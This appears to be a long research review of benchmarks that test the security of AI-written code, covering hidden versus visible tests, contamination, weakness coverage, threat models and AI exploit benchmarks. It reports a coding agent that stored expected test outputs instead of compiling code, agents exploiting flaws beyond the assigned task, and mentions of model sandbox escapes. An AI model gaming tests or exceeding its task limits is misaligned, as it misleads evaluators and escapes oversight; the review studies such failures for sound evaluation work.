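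Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden test results tended to be larger in larger projects. At the 90th percentile, which marks off the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, size alone explained only about a fifth of the variation.

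Deliberate exploitation was rare. In the clearest case, an agent asked to write a C compiler wrote a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests instead of compiling code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded the compiler because the other program scored higher on the visible tests.

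Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information needed to answer a combined query. Nothing suggests the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

The motive matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to trust a pass, since the program is faulty either way. More visible tests can help a model that can solve the problem but lacks information about it. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code.

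### Benchmarks in training data

Tests can also lose their independence before an evaluation begins. If a benchmark's tasks, solutions or tests are on the public internet, they may end up in later models' training data, which researchers call *contamination*.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found extensive signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bug fixes. They gave each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, but no access to the code. Human experts checked whether the model's answer contained details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, for example by naming the affected files, and recalled details of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%.

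To test whether recalling a task helped models solve it, the researchers disguised the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the programs did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. On bugs reported after the models' release, the same changes did not lower success rates, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that the models had relied partly on familiarity with the older projects.

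Like SWE-bench Verified, which is not a security benchmark, benchmarks built from CVEs may test models on material from their training data, since the flaws, advisories and fixes are public. Iranmanesh and colleagues withheld the CVE identifiers, the advisories' exploit text and the official patches from their agents and switched off web access. They acknowledge that this can't remove what a model learned in training. They think this knowledge could raise every tested method's scores but is less likely to explain the differences between methods that use the same model.

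A pass can still be accurate despite contamination. A model that remembers the official fix and reproduces it has written a program as secure as the official one. But its success is not a reason to expect the same result on a flaw it has never encountered.

One response is to keep producing new tasks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to create tasks in the style of BaxBench. GPT-5 invents and specifies a web application, writes functional tests and attacks for it, and checks them on sample solutions from four models, including GPT-5.

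In the first round of repairs to the sample solutions, GPT-5 receives the record of each run but not the test code, so that it does not adapt a solution to a faulty test. As in CASE-Bench, each attack must succeed on a vulnerable version of a program and fail on a secure one. GPT-5 makes one version from the other by adding or removing the vulnerability, using a description of it but not the attack.

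The researchers made 40 new scenarios this way. Each took about two hours and cost $3.90 on average, and a person spent about 15 minutes checking it, compared with three hours to write one by hand.

Models might do unusually well on tasks they helped to create. To check, von Arx and colleagues used different models to build another 40 scenarios, then compared both groups of creators with models that had worked on neither set. They found no systematic advantage for the creators, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets.

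Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on the new scenarios, wrote working programs in 83% of cases and got a joint pass in 36%. On BaxBench, the figures were 81% and 60%. The new applications are larger on average and the generated attacks tend to be stricter than the experts' attacks, so the drop from 60% to 36% should not be attributed to contamination.

The new scenarios are also public now, so they will be new only to models trained before their release. The system can still replace them cheaply, but so far it covers only web backends.

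### Prompts that name the tested weaknesses

Even if a model never sees the tests, its prompt may include the weaknesses they check for. Vero and colleagues tried two additions to BaxBench's ordinary prompt. One is an instruction to follow security best practices, and the other is the list of tested weaknesses that Farinha also used. Vero and colleagues call the list unrealistic because developers often could not know all of those weaknesses in advance, but they included it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

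Farinha reports the benchmark's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over all 14 frameworks.

| Prompt | Passed functional tests | Joint passes | Joint passes as a share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| List of tested weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

About four fifths of the rise in joint passes came from the general reminder to write secure code, which contains no information about the tests. With the list, a larger share of the working programs were secure, but fewer programs worked.

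Other models respond differently. In the original BaxBench experiments, the general reminder considerably helped the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but not the others. In the SecTDD study, a general reminder raised one Qwen model's share of programs passing all hidden CWEval tests from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 11.1%.

As Farinha points out, the benefit of listing weaknesses has been measured only on tests for those same weaknesses. For example, the attack in one scenario of Farinha's experiment sends a text pattern that takes the server an extremely long time to process. The program written with the ordinary prompt failed this test, and so did the one written with Farinha's security requirements, which did not cover the problem. The program written with the list of weaknesses passed because the list included this one.

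The list was much less effective at producing defences that BaxBench does not test. Farinha searched the 28 programs from each prompt for code that limits request rates or resource use. Such code appeared in 16 of the programs written with the requirements and in none of those written with the list. A text search cannot show that these defences work, but the programs without them did not score lower.

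## Weaknesses that no test looks for

A program can block every known attack on one flaw and still contain a different flaw that nobody tested for. One BaxBench scenario is a service that streams songs from a folder on the server. Its attacks target two weakness classes, path traversal and poor handling of exceptional conditions. A program that let one visitor use up all the server's memory could still get a joint pass. More variants of the path traversal attack would not reveal the memory flaw, because they test only for path traversal.

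### How many weaknesses the suites cover

BaxBench covers 13 weakness classes. Farinha counts one to four security tests per scenario, and no scenario lists more than five classes. Vero and colleagues chose classes that are severe and do not overlap. Nine of the 13 are on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. The other 16 entries on the list have no test of their own. Several are memory errors, which rarely occur in the languages BaxBench uses. Others are common risks for web applications, such as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf.

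Wu and colleagues compared benchmarks with MITRE's 2025 list and a shorter MITRE list of the ten classes of weakness behind vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Their comparison includes SecureAgentBench, which tests coding agents on C and C++ projects, and the Python tasks of *SECODEPLT* (2024), a large benchmark that also covers C, C++ and Java.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Classes from the 2025 top 25 | Classes from the ten known to be exploited |
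|---|---|---|---|
| A.S.E (first version) | 120 | 4 | 3 |
| SecureAgentBench | 105 | 7 | 3 |
| BaxBench | 392 | 9 | 4 |
| CWEval | 119 | 10 | 5 |
| SALLM | 100 | 11 | 6 |
| SecCodePLT (Python) | 1,345 | 13 | 5 |
| SusVibes | 186 | 16 | 6 |
| LSCBench | 450 | 21 | 8 |

LSCBench leads partly because Wu and colleagues selected its scenarios to cover these lists. A class counts as covered even if only one scenario tests it. For example, LSCBench has 18 scenarios for path traversal but only one for missing authorization.

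The table counts classes across all of a benchmark's tasks, but neither benchmark runs all its tests on any one program. BaxBench's attacks on a program cover an average of 3.3 of the benchmark's 13 classes. The median LSCBench scenario has five security tests, but the tests in a scenario all concern one known flaw, which the benchmark assigns to one class. BaxBench therefore tests more classes per program on average.

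### Tests built from past flaws

Benchmarks built from CVEs, such as CASE-Bench and LSCBench, show whether the old flaw has returned but give little evidence about new flaws in the rewritten code.

This matters more when the model writes more code. In LSCBench's largest tasks, the model replaces a median of 2,480 lines, while the official fixes involve a median of 18. Even so, for every model, the share of joint passes stayed level or rose from the smallest tasks to the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent with more freedom chooses its own checks, whereas the code around a small gap leads it to repeat the original mistake. Another possible explanation is that a model is less likely to recreate one particular flaw when it redesigns more of a project, and any new flaws it adds elsewhere do not lower its score. The scores cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

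The old flaw is still worth testing for, because programmers made that mistake in that code and models repeat it. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of LSCBench's six models and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

New flaws may also be rare in short pieces of code. *SECODEPLT* reports no vulnerable programs with a flaw outside the class the task was designed around. That is plausible for its Python tasks, where the code to write averages about eight lines, but it is weak evidence about whole applications. The paper acknowledges that a patch can pass every test and still introduce new bugs, although nearly all the passing patches inspected by hand were correct.

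Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, ran targeted tests on whole projects. The benchmark, EduCollab, contains three versions of a course-management web application, which ChatGPT wrote in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Cheng matched the application's features to nine of the ten risk categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks. But the 23 exploit tests for complete projects cover only three categories, with 16 tests for access control, three for authentication and four for software or data integrity.

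The application has a search function and pages that display users' text, both of which Cheng associates with injection attacks. The tests for smaller parts of the application cover injection, but the project-level tests do not. If a model introduced an injection flaw while repairing a listed flaw in a complete project, the exploit tests would probably not detect it. Cheng states that each test targets one listed vulnerability and that the suite is not a general security scan.

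### Two suites for the same programs

Researchers can estimate what a test suite misses by running a second suite on the same programs. Von Arx and colleagues did this for BaxBench using AutoBaxBuilder, their system for generating tests with language models. GPT-5 wrote 71 security tests for the original 28 scenarios. It had no web access, and its training data ended before BaxBench's release, so it could not copy BaxBench's expert-written tests.

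The researchers then ran both suites on the same model-written programs, 2,227 of which passed both sets of functional tests. The generated attacks marked more than twice as many of these programs insecure as the experts' attacks did, but missed 164 (7%) that the experts' attacks had broken.

In six scenarios, the generated tests cover classes of weakness that the experts' tests do not. For a service that searches files, the experts tested whether a user could reach files outside the intended folder. GPT-5 added a test for command injection, because a program might pass the search text to a command-line tool. In another 11 scenarios, both suites test for the same weakness, but the generated tests are more thorough. For an image-sharing service, the experts' test replaces the image with a web page that contains a script. The generated test also tries two files in SVG, an image format that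 can contain scripts.

Most of the additional findings were probably for improper input validation. The generated tests flagged 48% of working programs for this weakness, which BaxBench's experts had listed for only two of the 28 scenarios, but flagged almost none for command injection. Although twice as many programs were flagged, the danger is not necessarily twice as great, because accepting a malformed value is often less serious than running an attacker's command.

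The sample programs that test authors study also influence what they test for. GPT-5 first developed its tests using sample solutions written with FastAPI, a Python framework. Von Arx and colleagues repeated the process with samples written in Fastify, a JavaScript framework, and ran the new tests on the same programs. The new tests flagged 5% of working programs for command injection and 4% for code injection, compared with about 0% for each with the original tests.

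The generated tests missed flaws in 164 programs, many of which stored passwords in readable form. BaxBench's experts had found this flaw by scanning the database, a check that GPT-5 never proposed. But only 9% of the missed cases involved a general weakness that GPT-5 had not identified. In 74%, it had proposed an attack and then discarded it because, within the permitted number of revisions, the attack did not reliably distinguish secure sample programs from insecure ones. This filter kept false alarms out of the suite, but it also removed attacks that could have found real flaws.

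One of the researchers read all 71 remaining tests and judged only one unsound. Three of the researchers and a colleague rated 31 tests from 12 randomly chosen scenarios, six from BaxBench and six newly generated. They judged the test sound in about 97% of their ratings and agreed with each other on 87% of the tests.

The raters found coverage much harder to judge. In 71% of ratings, they thought a test would catch most forms of its target flaw, but they agreed on only 23% of the tests. Even people who have read a test closely may disagree about how much it misses.

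### What a test can observe

Test authors leave out some weaknesses because they do not think of them, and others because an attack produces no clear sign of harm.

| Weakness | What a test could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | A sanitizer report | The attack has to reach the flaw |
| Path traversal | A secret from a protected file in the reply | The attack has to reach the flaw |
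| Weak random numbers | A token that the tester predicted | Each token looks random by itself |
| Hard-coded secret | Usually nothing in the program's behaviour | The secret is in the code |
| Timing leak | Small differences in response time | Other activity on the machine hides them |
| Race condition | A wrong result when two requests overlap | The harmful overlap may not occur during the test |
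| Poor logging | A missing or misleading log entry | The tester has to know what the program should record |
| Missing rate limit | A server that keeps accepting login attempts | The specification may set no limit |

The clearest tests check for an effect that ordinary use could not produce. In one example from the *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, the model repairs a function that runs a system command to measure network delay. The attacks use several methods to try to add a second command that creates a file with a random name. If the file appears, the attack has worked, and nobody needs to interpret the program's output.

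A password-reset token generated with a predictable random number generator works normally, so a tester has to predict another token to demonstrate the flaw. Pourleyli and colleagues' system tried to confirm such flaws by running attacks. *SECODEPLT* instead detects at least one form of this weakness with a rule that inspects the code.

Giving the harness more access can reveal hidden weaknesses. BaxBench, for example, scans the database for readable passwords. Extra access helps less with race conditions, because the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Wu and colleagues included race conditions among their priorities for Go, C and C++ when they selected LSCBench's scenarios, but none of the final 150 scenarios is labeled as one.

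Testers can measure a server's resource use but may disagree about how much counts as resource exhaustion. BaxBench's tests usually check whether a small request makes the server use a lot of memory. The tests that GPT-5 generated often send many requests at once. But a server can be expected to use more memory when it is busy, and protection against floods of requests often belongs in the web server's configuration, outside the code the model wrote.

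In von Arx and colleagues' expert review, each resource-exhaustion finding was rejected by at least one rater. The researchers left this class out of their main results because a test that fails good programs would make the figures less accurate. A program can therefore count as secure in those results even if one visitor can make it unavailable by using up its resources.

Programs also earn no credit for defences that a benchmark does not test. Besides limits on request rates and resource use, Farinha found two untested defences in the 28 BaxBench programs written with the security requirements. Five programs locked an account after repeated failed logins, and 16 contained code to protect their logs. With the ordinary prompt, no program locked accounts and one contained code to protect its logs.

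### Verdicts by vote

SecCodeBench-V2 has language models vote on weaknesses that its executed tests cannot settle, with an odd number of judges to avoid ties. The benchmark has 98 cases in 22 weakness classes, which researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University derived from past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's code.

The vote lets the benchmark include flaws that would otherwise have no test, but it lacks the main advantage of an exploit test, which is that a working exploit demonstrates harm. A vote for "insecure" is an opinion about the code, so the judges can fail secure code as well as pass insecure code, as Patir and colleagues' comparison with human labels showed. The vote also does not come with an attack that a developer can replay.

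These hard-to-observe weaknesses also have little influence on the final score. Cryptography, randomness, hard-coded credentials and information exposure account for six of the 98 cases, all in Java, while SQL injection alone accounts for 13. The benchmark gives critical flaws four times the weight of medium ones, and rates a flaw as medium if exploiting it depends on preconditions such as access to the source code or the ability to break a cipher.

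This may partly reflect which flaws Alibaba's engineers had found in their own code, since the benchmark's cases came from those flaws. But flaws that are easy to demonstrate are also easier to find and record, so a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities will tend to contain more of them.

### Flaws between components

Some flaws exist only in the combination of two pieces of code. *SECODEPLT* includes a function that checks the dimensions of a photograph before another function decompresses it. The check rejects images that are too large or have zero width or height. But the decompression code works correctly only if the width is even, and the check does not require that. Someone who saw only the checking function would have no reason to add the requirement.

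To make such tasks fair, the benchmark gives the model the code of related functions. It then puts the model's function back into the full project before running the attack. A test of the checking function alone would have no decompression code to crash, so the program would pass.

Access rules can also depend on several parts of an application. EduCollab's project-level tests include attempts to change memberships in another course or overwrite another student's submission. To block these, the program has to check that the user has logged in and that their identity and role allow them to change that particular course or submission. None of the project-level tests targets insecure design, for which Cheng gives the example of a teaching assistant who could promote themselves to administrator.

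Flaws can also come from code the model did not write. BaxBench's prompt lists the packages the model may use, often with exact version numbers, and SecCodeBench-V2 also restricts the libraries. These restrictions make the tests repeatable and prevent a missing library from ruining a run, but they also mean that neither benchmark measures whether a model would choose an outdated or malicious package if free to do so. Cheng leaves out software supply-chain failures, the one OWASP category with no matching feature in EduCollab, because they arise mainly from the choice of dependencies and from how developers build and deploy the software.

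### Stating the scope

A narrow suite can still be useful if its users know what it covers. The SecCodeBench-V2 report argues that narrow tasks allow more thorough tests. Each task concerns one function and one weakness, experts write several attacks where they can, and other experts review them. The report describes a pass as evidence of security under the benchmark's own threat model and specified behaviour. A company worried about SQL injection can learn something from the 13 cases on it, even though the benchmark has none on race conditions.

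Narrow test suites can also be good enough to compare models. Von Arx and colleagues' generated attacks were much stricter than the experts' attacks, but the models' scores followed similar trends on both suites. If every model tends to make the same kinds of mistakes, a suite that tests for only some of those mistakes may still rank the models correctly, even when it greatly overstates how many of their programs are secure.

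This defence is weaker when someone shortens the result to "secure" and applies it to a single program. A more useful report would name the weakness classes tested, the number of attacks for each and the important classes left out. For the song-streaming service, that could mean reporting that no path traversal attack succeeded and that nobody tested memory use, so a developer could decide whether the missing test matters.

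Farinha proposes measuring the share of applicable security requirements that a program meets. This would count account lockouts and safe logging even if no exploit test checks for them. In the BaxBench experiment, the model was told to follow numbered requirements, and 27 of the 28 programs cited them in the code. For 15 requirements that each correspond to a single defence, 192 of 202 citations were in files that contained that defence. The citations make the code easier to check, but a defence that is present may still not work.

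A list of requirements can also miss weaknesses. Outside experts had not reviewed the content of Farinha's manual, and in the scenario with the text pattern that could stall a server, none of the 41 selected requirements covered that attack.

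## The threat model behind a passing result

People who write exploit tests choose which weaknesses to cover. They also decide where each attack starts, what the attacker already knows and which damage to check for. These decisions form a threat model, even if nobody writes it down, and a pass is no evidence of security against attackers who do not fit it.

### The parts of a threat model

A full threat model describes six things:

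- *Access*: what the attacker can reach at the start, such as a public website, an account on it or the internal network.
- *Knowledge*: what the attacker knows about the program, such as its interface, its source code or its past flaws.
- *Budget*: the time, money and skill the attacker can spend.
- *Entry points*: the places where the program accepts input that the attacker controls.
- *Assets*: what the program should protect, such as patient records or the server's availability.
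- *Harm*: the effect that counts as a successful attack.

Few projects spell out their threat model. When Shakevsky and colleagues searched 50 widely used systems for exploitable flaws, they found no precise threat models, so they had language models read each project's official documentation and infer how people deploy the system and which inputs come from untrusted outsiders. Their verdict that a flaw is exploitable therefore depends partly on those inferences.

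Entry points are easy to overlook. Shakevsky and colleagues describe a 2026 flaw in telnetd, a server for remote login. A remote user could get full control without a password by setting an environment variable that telnetd passed unchecked to the program that verifies passwords. A tester who attacked only the login prompt would have missed this flaw, which left more than 212,000 devices on the internet open to attack.

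### What two test designs leave out

A reader can often infer an unstated threat model from the tests. BaxBench sends requests to a web server. CyberGym, a benchmark of more than a thousand known flaws, requires an AI agent to produce a single malformed raw input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026). Patch testers replay the same kind of input.

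| | Requests to a web API | A malformed file for a parser |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can send requests from outside | Can get the program to open one file |
| Knowledge | The interface specification | Usually the source code and a description of the flaw |
| Budget | A few prepared attacks | One final input, after trial and error |
| Entry points | The server's endpoints | The contents of the file |
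| Assets | Files, stored data, control of the server | The program's memory |
| Harm | For example, a command runs on the server | A crash that the patched version does not have |

BaxBench's scan for readable passwords does not fit its column because it implies a different attacker, one who has already stolen the database. A single test suite can therefore mix several threat models.

Both designs leave out some common attackers:

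- *Insiders.* An administrator can copy the database without sending a single request to the API, and a developer can add a back door.
- *Thieves of credentials.* Someone with a doctor's password can send the same requests as the doctor.
- *Eavesdroppers.* The harness talks to the program directly, so nobody on the network can read or alter the messages.
- *Suppliers of malicious code.* A compromised library can do damage whatever the request or file contains.

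The parser design also leaves out an attacker who changes the file while the program is reading it, or who controls the program's command-line options. Iranmanesh and colleagues, however, count command-line arguments among the inputs an attacker may control. Whether that is realistic depends on the product. The owner of a laptop chooses the options for an image converter that runs on it, but a website that builds the same command from an online form may let a stranger choose them.

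These omissions are not mistakes, because no image parser can protect its users from a dishonest administrator. But somebody has to deal with that risk, and the parser passing its exploit tests is no reason to think that anyone has.

### An attacker with an account

One CASE-Bench task, taken from the open-source medical records system OpenEMR, shows how much can depend on the choice of attacker. In the vulnerable version, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record (CVE-2022-2732). The model has to rewrite the part of the page that handles amendments.

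The project allows only users with a particular permission to make amendments, but the task description does not mention this rule. The file the model has to complete checks a different permission, and only to decide how to display a form. Similar pages have no permission check. The right check appears in another file, on the page that shows a patient's details.

The exploit test logs in as a user who lacks permission to amend records and tries to amend one. The functional tests log in as a clinician who has that permission. Yu and colleagues found that some programs checked only that the user was logged in, while others required administrator rights.

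| Who may amend a record | Anonymous visitor | Logged-in user without permission | Clinician with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has logged in | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Holders of the permission | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Administrators only | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the program in the middle row is correct. The one in the top row fails the exploit test, and the one in the bottom row fails the functional tests because it locks out the clinician. If the tests had instead used an anonymous attacker and an administrator as the ordinary user, all three programs would have passed both sets of tests.

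Six models wrote three programs each, with different amounts of the project's other code in view.

| What the models saw besides the unfinished file | Secure programs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Code chosen to help the program work | At most 3 |
| Related code and general security advice | 1 |
| Code and checks on the path from the web form to the database | 6 |
| The relevant checks and path, as marked by experts | 12 |

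Farinha distinguishes between models that cannot implement a defence and models that lack the information that it is required. Most of the failures here came from missing information, since two thirds of the programs were secure once the models were given the rule. But four of the 18 programs written with the experts' selection ran the check only after processing the request, which was too late to stop the attack.

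Other access-control tasks show the same pattern. In CASE-Bench's 25 tasks of this type, 2.0% of programs were secure when the models were given only the unfinished file, and 17.6% when they were also given the code experts had marked. For memory errors, the shares were 16.2% and 26.2%. A check that an array index is within bounds looks much the same in every project, but the rules about who may edit what differ between organisations.

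The experts also judged whether a model could work out the required security property. In 38 of the 145 tasks, the description and the unfinished file were enough. In 99, the model also needed other code from the project. In the remaining eight, even that was not enough, so a model could only guess what the tests would check.

### The same program at different levels of risk

Even a complete list of permissions does not show how much security a program needs. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a catalogue of security requirements from the non-profit OWASP, has three levels for this reason. The same program, with the same test results, can meet the requirements for one level and fall short of those for a higher one.

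Farinha's manual of security requirements also uses three levels. An organisation rates each application by how exposed it is, how sensitive its data are and how much damage a failure would do. The combined score determines the level, and each requirement lists the levels at which it applies. A security engineer has to approve the rating at the upper two levels. Regulations can make some requirements mandatory at any level.

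Suppose a program for booking medical appointments has passed the stronger of the two test suites from the earlier batch of 100 programs, which leaves a 9% chance that it is vulnerable. If a developer uses it for a demonstration with invented patients, a break-in might cost $1,000 to clean up. The expected loss is then at most $90, and the developer could reasonably stop testing. If a hospital uses it and a break-in would cost $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $900,000, so the hospital would need to keep testing.

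The benchmarks in Farinha's study do not assign their tasks to risk levels, so Farinha used the middle level for every task, whether a calculator or a login service, and did not test how another level would change the results. Requirements from the wrong level can also do harm. When the prompt included the requirements, 21 of the 28 BaxBench programs turned off the pages that document the server's interface. None did with the other prompts. Turning those pages off may suit a hospital's internal service, but it would annoy customers who need the documentation to use a public one.

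### From the container to the deployment

Test containers are simpler and cleaner than the systems where programs end up running. Yu and colleagues give every program a fresh container so one attack cannot affect the next result. A service that has run for years has old accounts, changed settings and leftover files, any of which can create a route for attack that did not exist in the container.

Rebuilding a realistic environment takes work. Shakevsky and colleagues automatically check that the version, libraries, optional features and deployment settings match those the suspected flaw requires. Environments for old flaws are even harder to rebuild. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects, notes that researchers found many of them on much older systems, such as Ubuntu 16.04, where current AI agents need adaptation to run.

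A server's privileges determine how much damage an attack can do. A path traversal attack may reach only harmless files if the server runs under an account with few rights, but it can reach every file on the machine if an administrator starts the same server with full rights. A test that checks whether the attack can reach one protected file could therefore pass in the test container and fail on the real server.

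*Mitigations* are protections in the operating system, the compiler or the program's own design that make flaws harder to exploit. For example, many systems load a program's code and data at random places in memory so that attackers cannot predict their location. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured how much such protections help. They gave AI agents 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. Each came with an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent had two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code.

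With the mitigations off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated those successful tasks with standard mitigations on, the numbers fell to 45 and 21. An exploit that works in an unprotected container may therefore fail against a well-configured server. A program that survives an attack only because of a mitigation may also be exploitable on a cheap device that lacks it.

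The result of an exploit test also depends on how the program is compiled. Sanitizers stop a program at its first memory error, which helps testers detect the flaw but prevents an attacker from exploiting it. Wang and colleagues therefore had to recompile the ordinary programs without sanitizers. Testers who want to both detect flaws and measure their danger may need two builds of the same program.

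Neighbouring services can make a small flaw serious. An attacker who tricks a server into sending requests on their behalf gains little if the server runs in a container with nothing else on its network. In a company's data centre, the same server may be able to reach a billing system that accepts every request from inside the network. The test that Shakevsky and colleagues use can detect such requests, but it does not show how a real neighbouring service would respond to them.

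### How a pass ages

Running the same attacks on the same code in the same container should give the same result years later. But as attackers improve, a passing result becomes weaker evidence that real attacks would fail. Four weeks after the telnetd flaw became public, another CVE was published for a way around the patch's input checks. The original attack would have failed against the patched code on both dates.

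A result of "no exploit found" therefore needs to state who searched, with what budget, and when. ExploitGym shows how much the searcher matters. Claude Opus 4.6 found about 15 exploits, nearly all in the first half hour, and gained almost nothing when the limit rose to six hours. Mythos Preview kept finding new ones well past two hours. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 7 times, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. All the models together, including the longer runs, exploited 239 flaws, about 50% more than the best single model did in two hours.

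The agents also went beyond the limits of the task. Mythos Preview achieved unauthorised code execution in 69 further cases, and GPT-5.5 in 90, by using a different flaw from the one the researchers had given them. The researchers left these exploits out of the main score, but a real attacker would find them just as useful.

Budget and skill can substitute for each other. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on roughly a thousand runs of Mythos to search the operating system OpenBSD, according to figures that Shakevsky and colleagues cite. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one run has a 0.1% chance of finding a program's last remaining flaw, and that runs are independent. A thousand runs then find it with probability

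1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If a newer model has a 1% chance per run, 100 runs are enough for the same 63%. By the 3/n rule, a thousand clean runs with the older model would support an upper bound of about 0.3% on that model's chance per run, but they would not bound the newer model's chance.

This is a near-term concern because the measured skill of AI systems rose quickly in 2026. The best agents initially reproduced about a fifth of the flaws in CyberGym. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber later reproduced 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%, according to OpenAI figures in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Anthropic wrote that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview at its release. ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, appeared soon afterwards.

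OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model, released in September 2026, with its predecessor on both benchmarks. OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results from FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

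| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

During the test on recent flaws, GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's next model had further improved at finding vulnerabilities.

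The ExploitGym scores in this table are not comparable with those in the original study, because the settings may differ. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in that study but 26% in the OpenAI figures that Machine Heart reported. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that stop the public product from writing exploits. In the ExploitGym study, OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. The scores therefore measure what the models can do, and an attacker would still need access to an unrestricted model of similar strength.

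Code that passed an old exploit test needs a new search for exploits, even if nobody has changed it. Rerunning the old attacks still helps catch accidental changes, but it does not test the program against a stronger attacker.

### Whether other assurances are different

Every assurance depends on assumptions, so having a threat model is not in itself a reason to reject an exploit test. A mathematical proof about a program depends on its specification and on a model of the machine, and human reviewers depend on being told what the program is for. An assurance with stated limits is still worth having.

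A valid proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, so a more skilled attacker gains nothing as long as those assumptions hold. Exploit tests cover only the attacks that somebody ran, so someone with more skill can succeed even when every assumption of the threat model holds. This happened with the archive library plexus-utils. The attacker's access, the entry point and the harm were the same in 2025 as in 2016, and the new attack differed from the old one only in the name of a folder.

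Assumptions are also easier to leave unstated in a test than in a proof. A proof requires first stating what the program must guarantee, but a tester can write a working attack without deciding whether to consider insiders or stolen passwords. The reader then has to infer the threat model from the attack scripts.

Exploit tests run the compiled program together with its libraries, so they can expose faults in parts that a proof about the source code may assume are correct.

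## What static analysis, fuzzing, review and proof add

Developers can also look for flaws by scanning the source code, running it on random inputs, having experts review it or writing a mathematical proof. These methods cover some of what exploit tests miss, but a clean result means something different for each.

| Method | What it examines | What a clean result means | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
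| Exploit test | The running program under prepared attacks | Those attacks did no harm that the oracle could detect | Misses other attacks |
| Static analysis | The source code, without running it | No code matched the tool's rules | Misses flaws the rules do not describe, and flags safe code |
| Fuzzing | The running program under many generated inputs | None of those inputs caused a visible failure | Misses silent harm and inputs it cannot generate |
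| Expert review | The code, the design or the running program | These people found nothing in the time they had | Depends on skill and time |
| Formal proof | The code against a written specification | Every allowed input meets the specification | The specification may be wrong, or the machine may differ from the model of it |

### Static analysis against exploits

A static analyser such as CodeQL can trace a value from where a program receives it to a dangerous operation, such as a database query, and warn if no check lies in between. This covers code that no test runs, and the warning points to a particular line. But the number of paths through a program can grow exponentially with its size, and somebody has to write a rule for each kind of flaw. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives these two problems as the reasons static checks of patches miss many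 flaws.

Yu and colleagues measured how often static analysis gives the same result as exploits. They ran two static analysers, CodeQL and Joern, on the 28,984 model-written programs from their CASE-Bench experiments that passed the functional tests. They used queries for each task's weakness class and counted only alarms whose path crossed the code the model had written.

| | Resisted the exploit | Exploited | Total |
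|---|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 | 13,916 |
| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 | 15,068 |
| Total | 7,039 | 21,945 | 28,984 |

Static analysis and the exploit tests gave different results on 36.8% of the programs. Static analysis missed 40% of the exploited programs and flagged 27% of those that resisted. The two methods agreed on the other 63%, but two unrelated checks that flagged programs at these rates would agree on about 51% by chance.

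A clean scan was therefore weak evidence of security. The exploits worked on 63% of the programs without an alarm, compared with 87% of those with one and 76% of all the programs.

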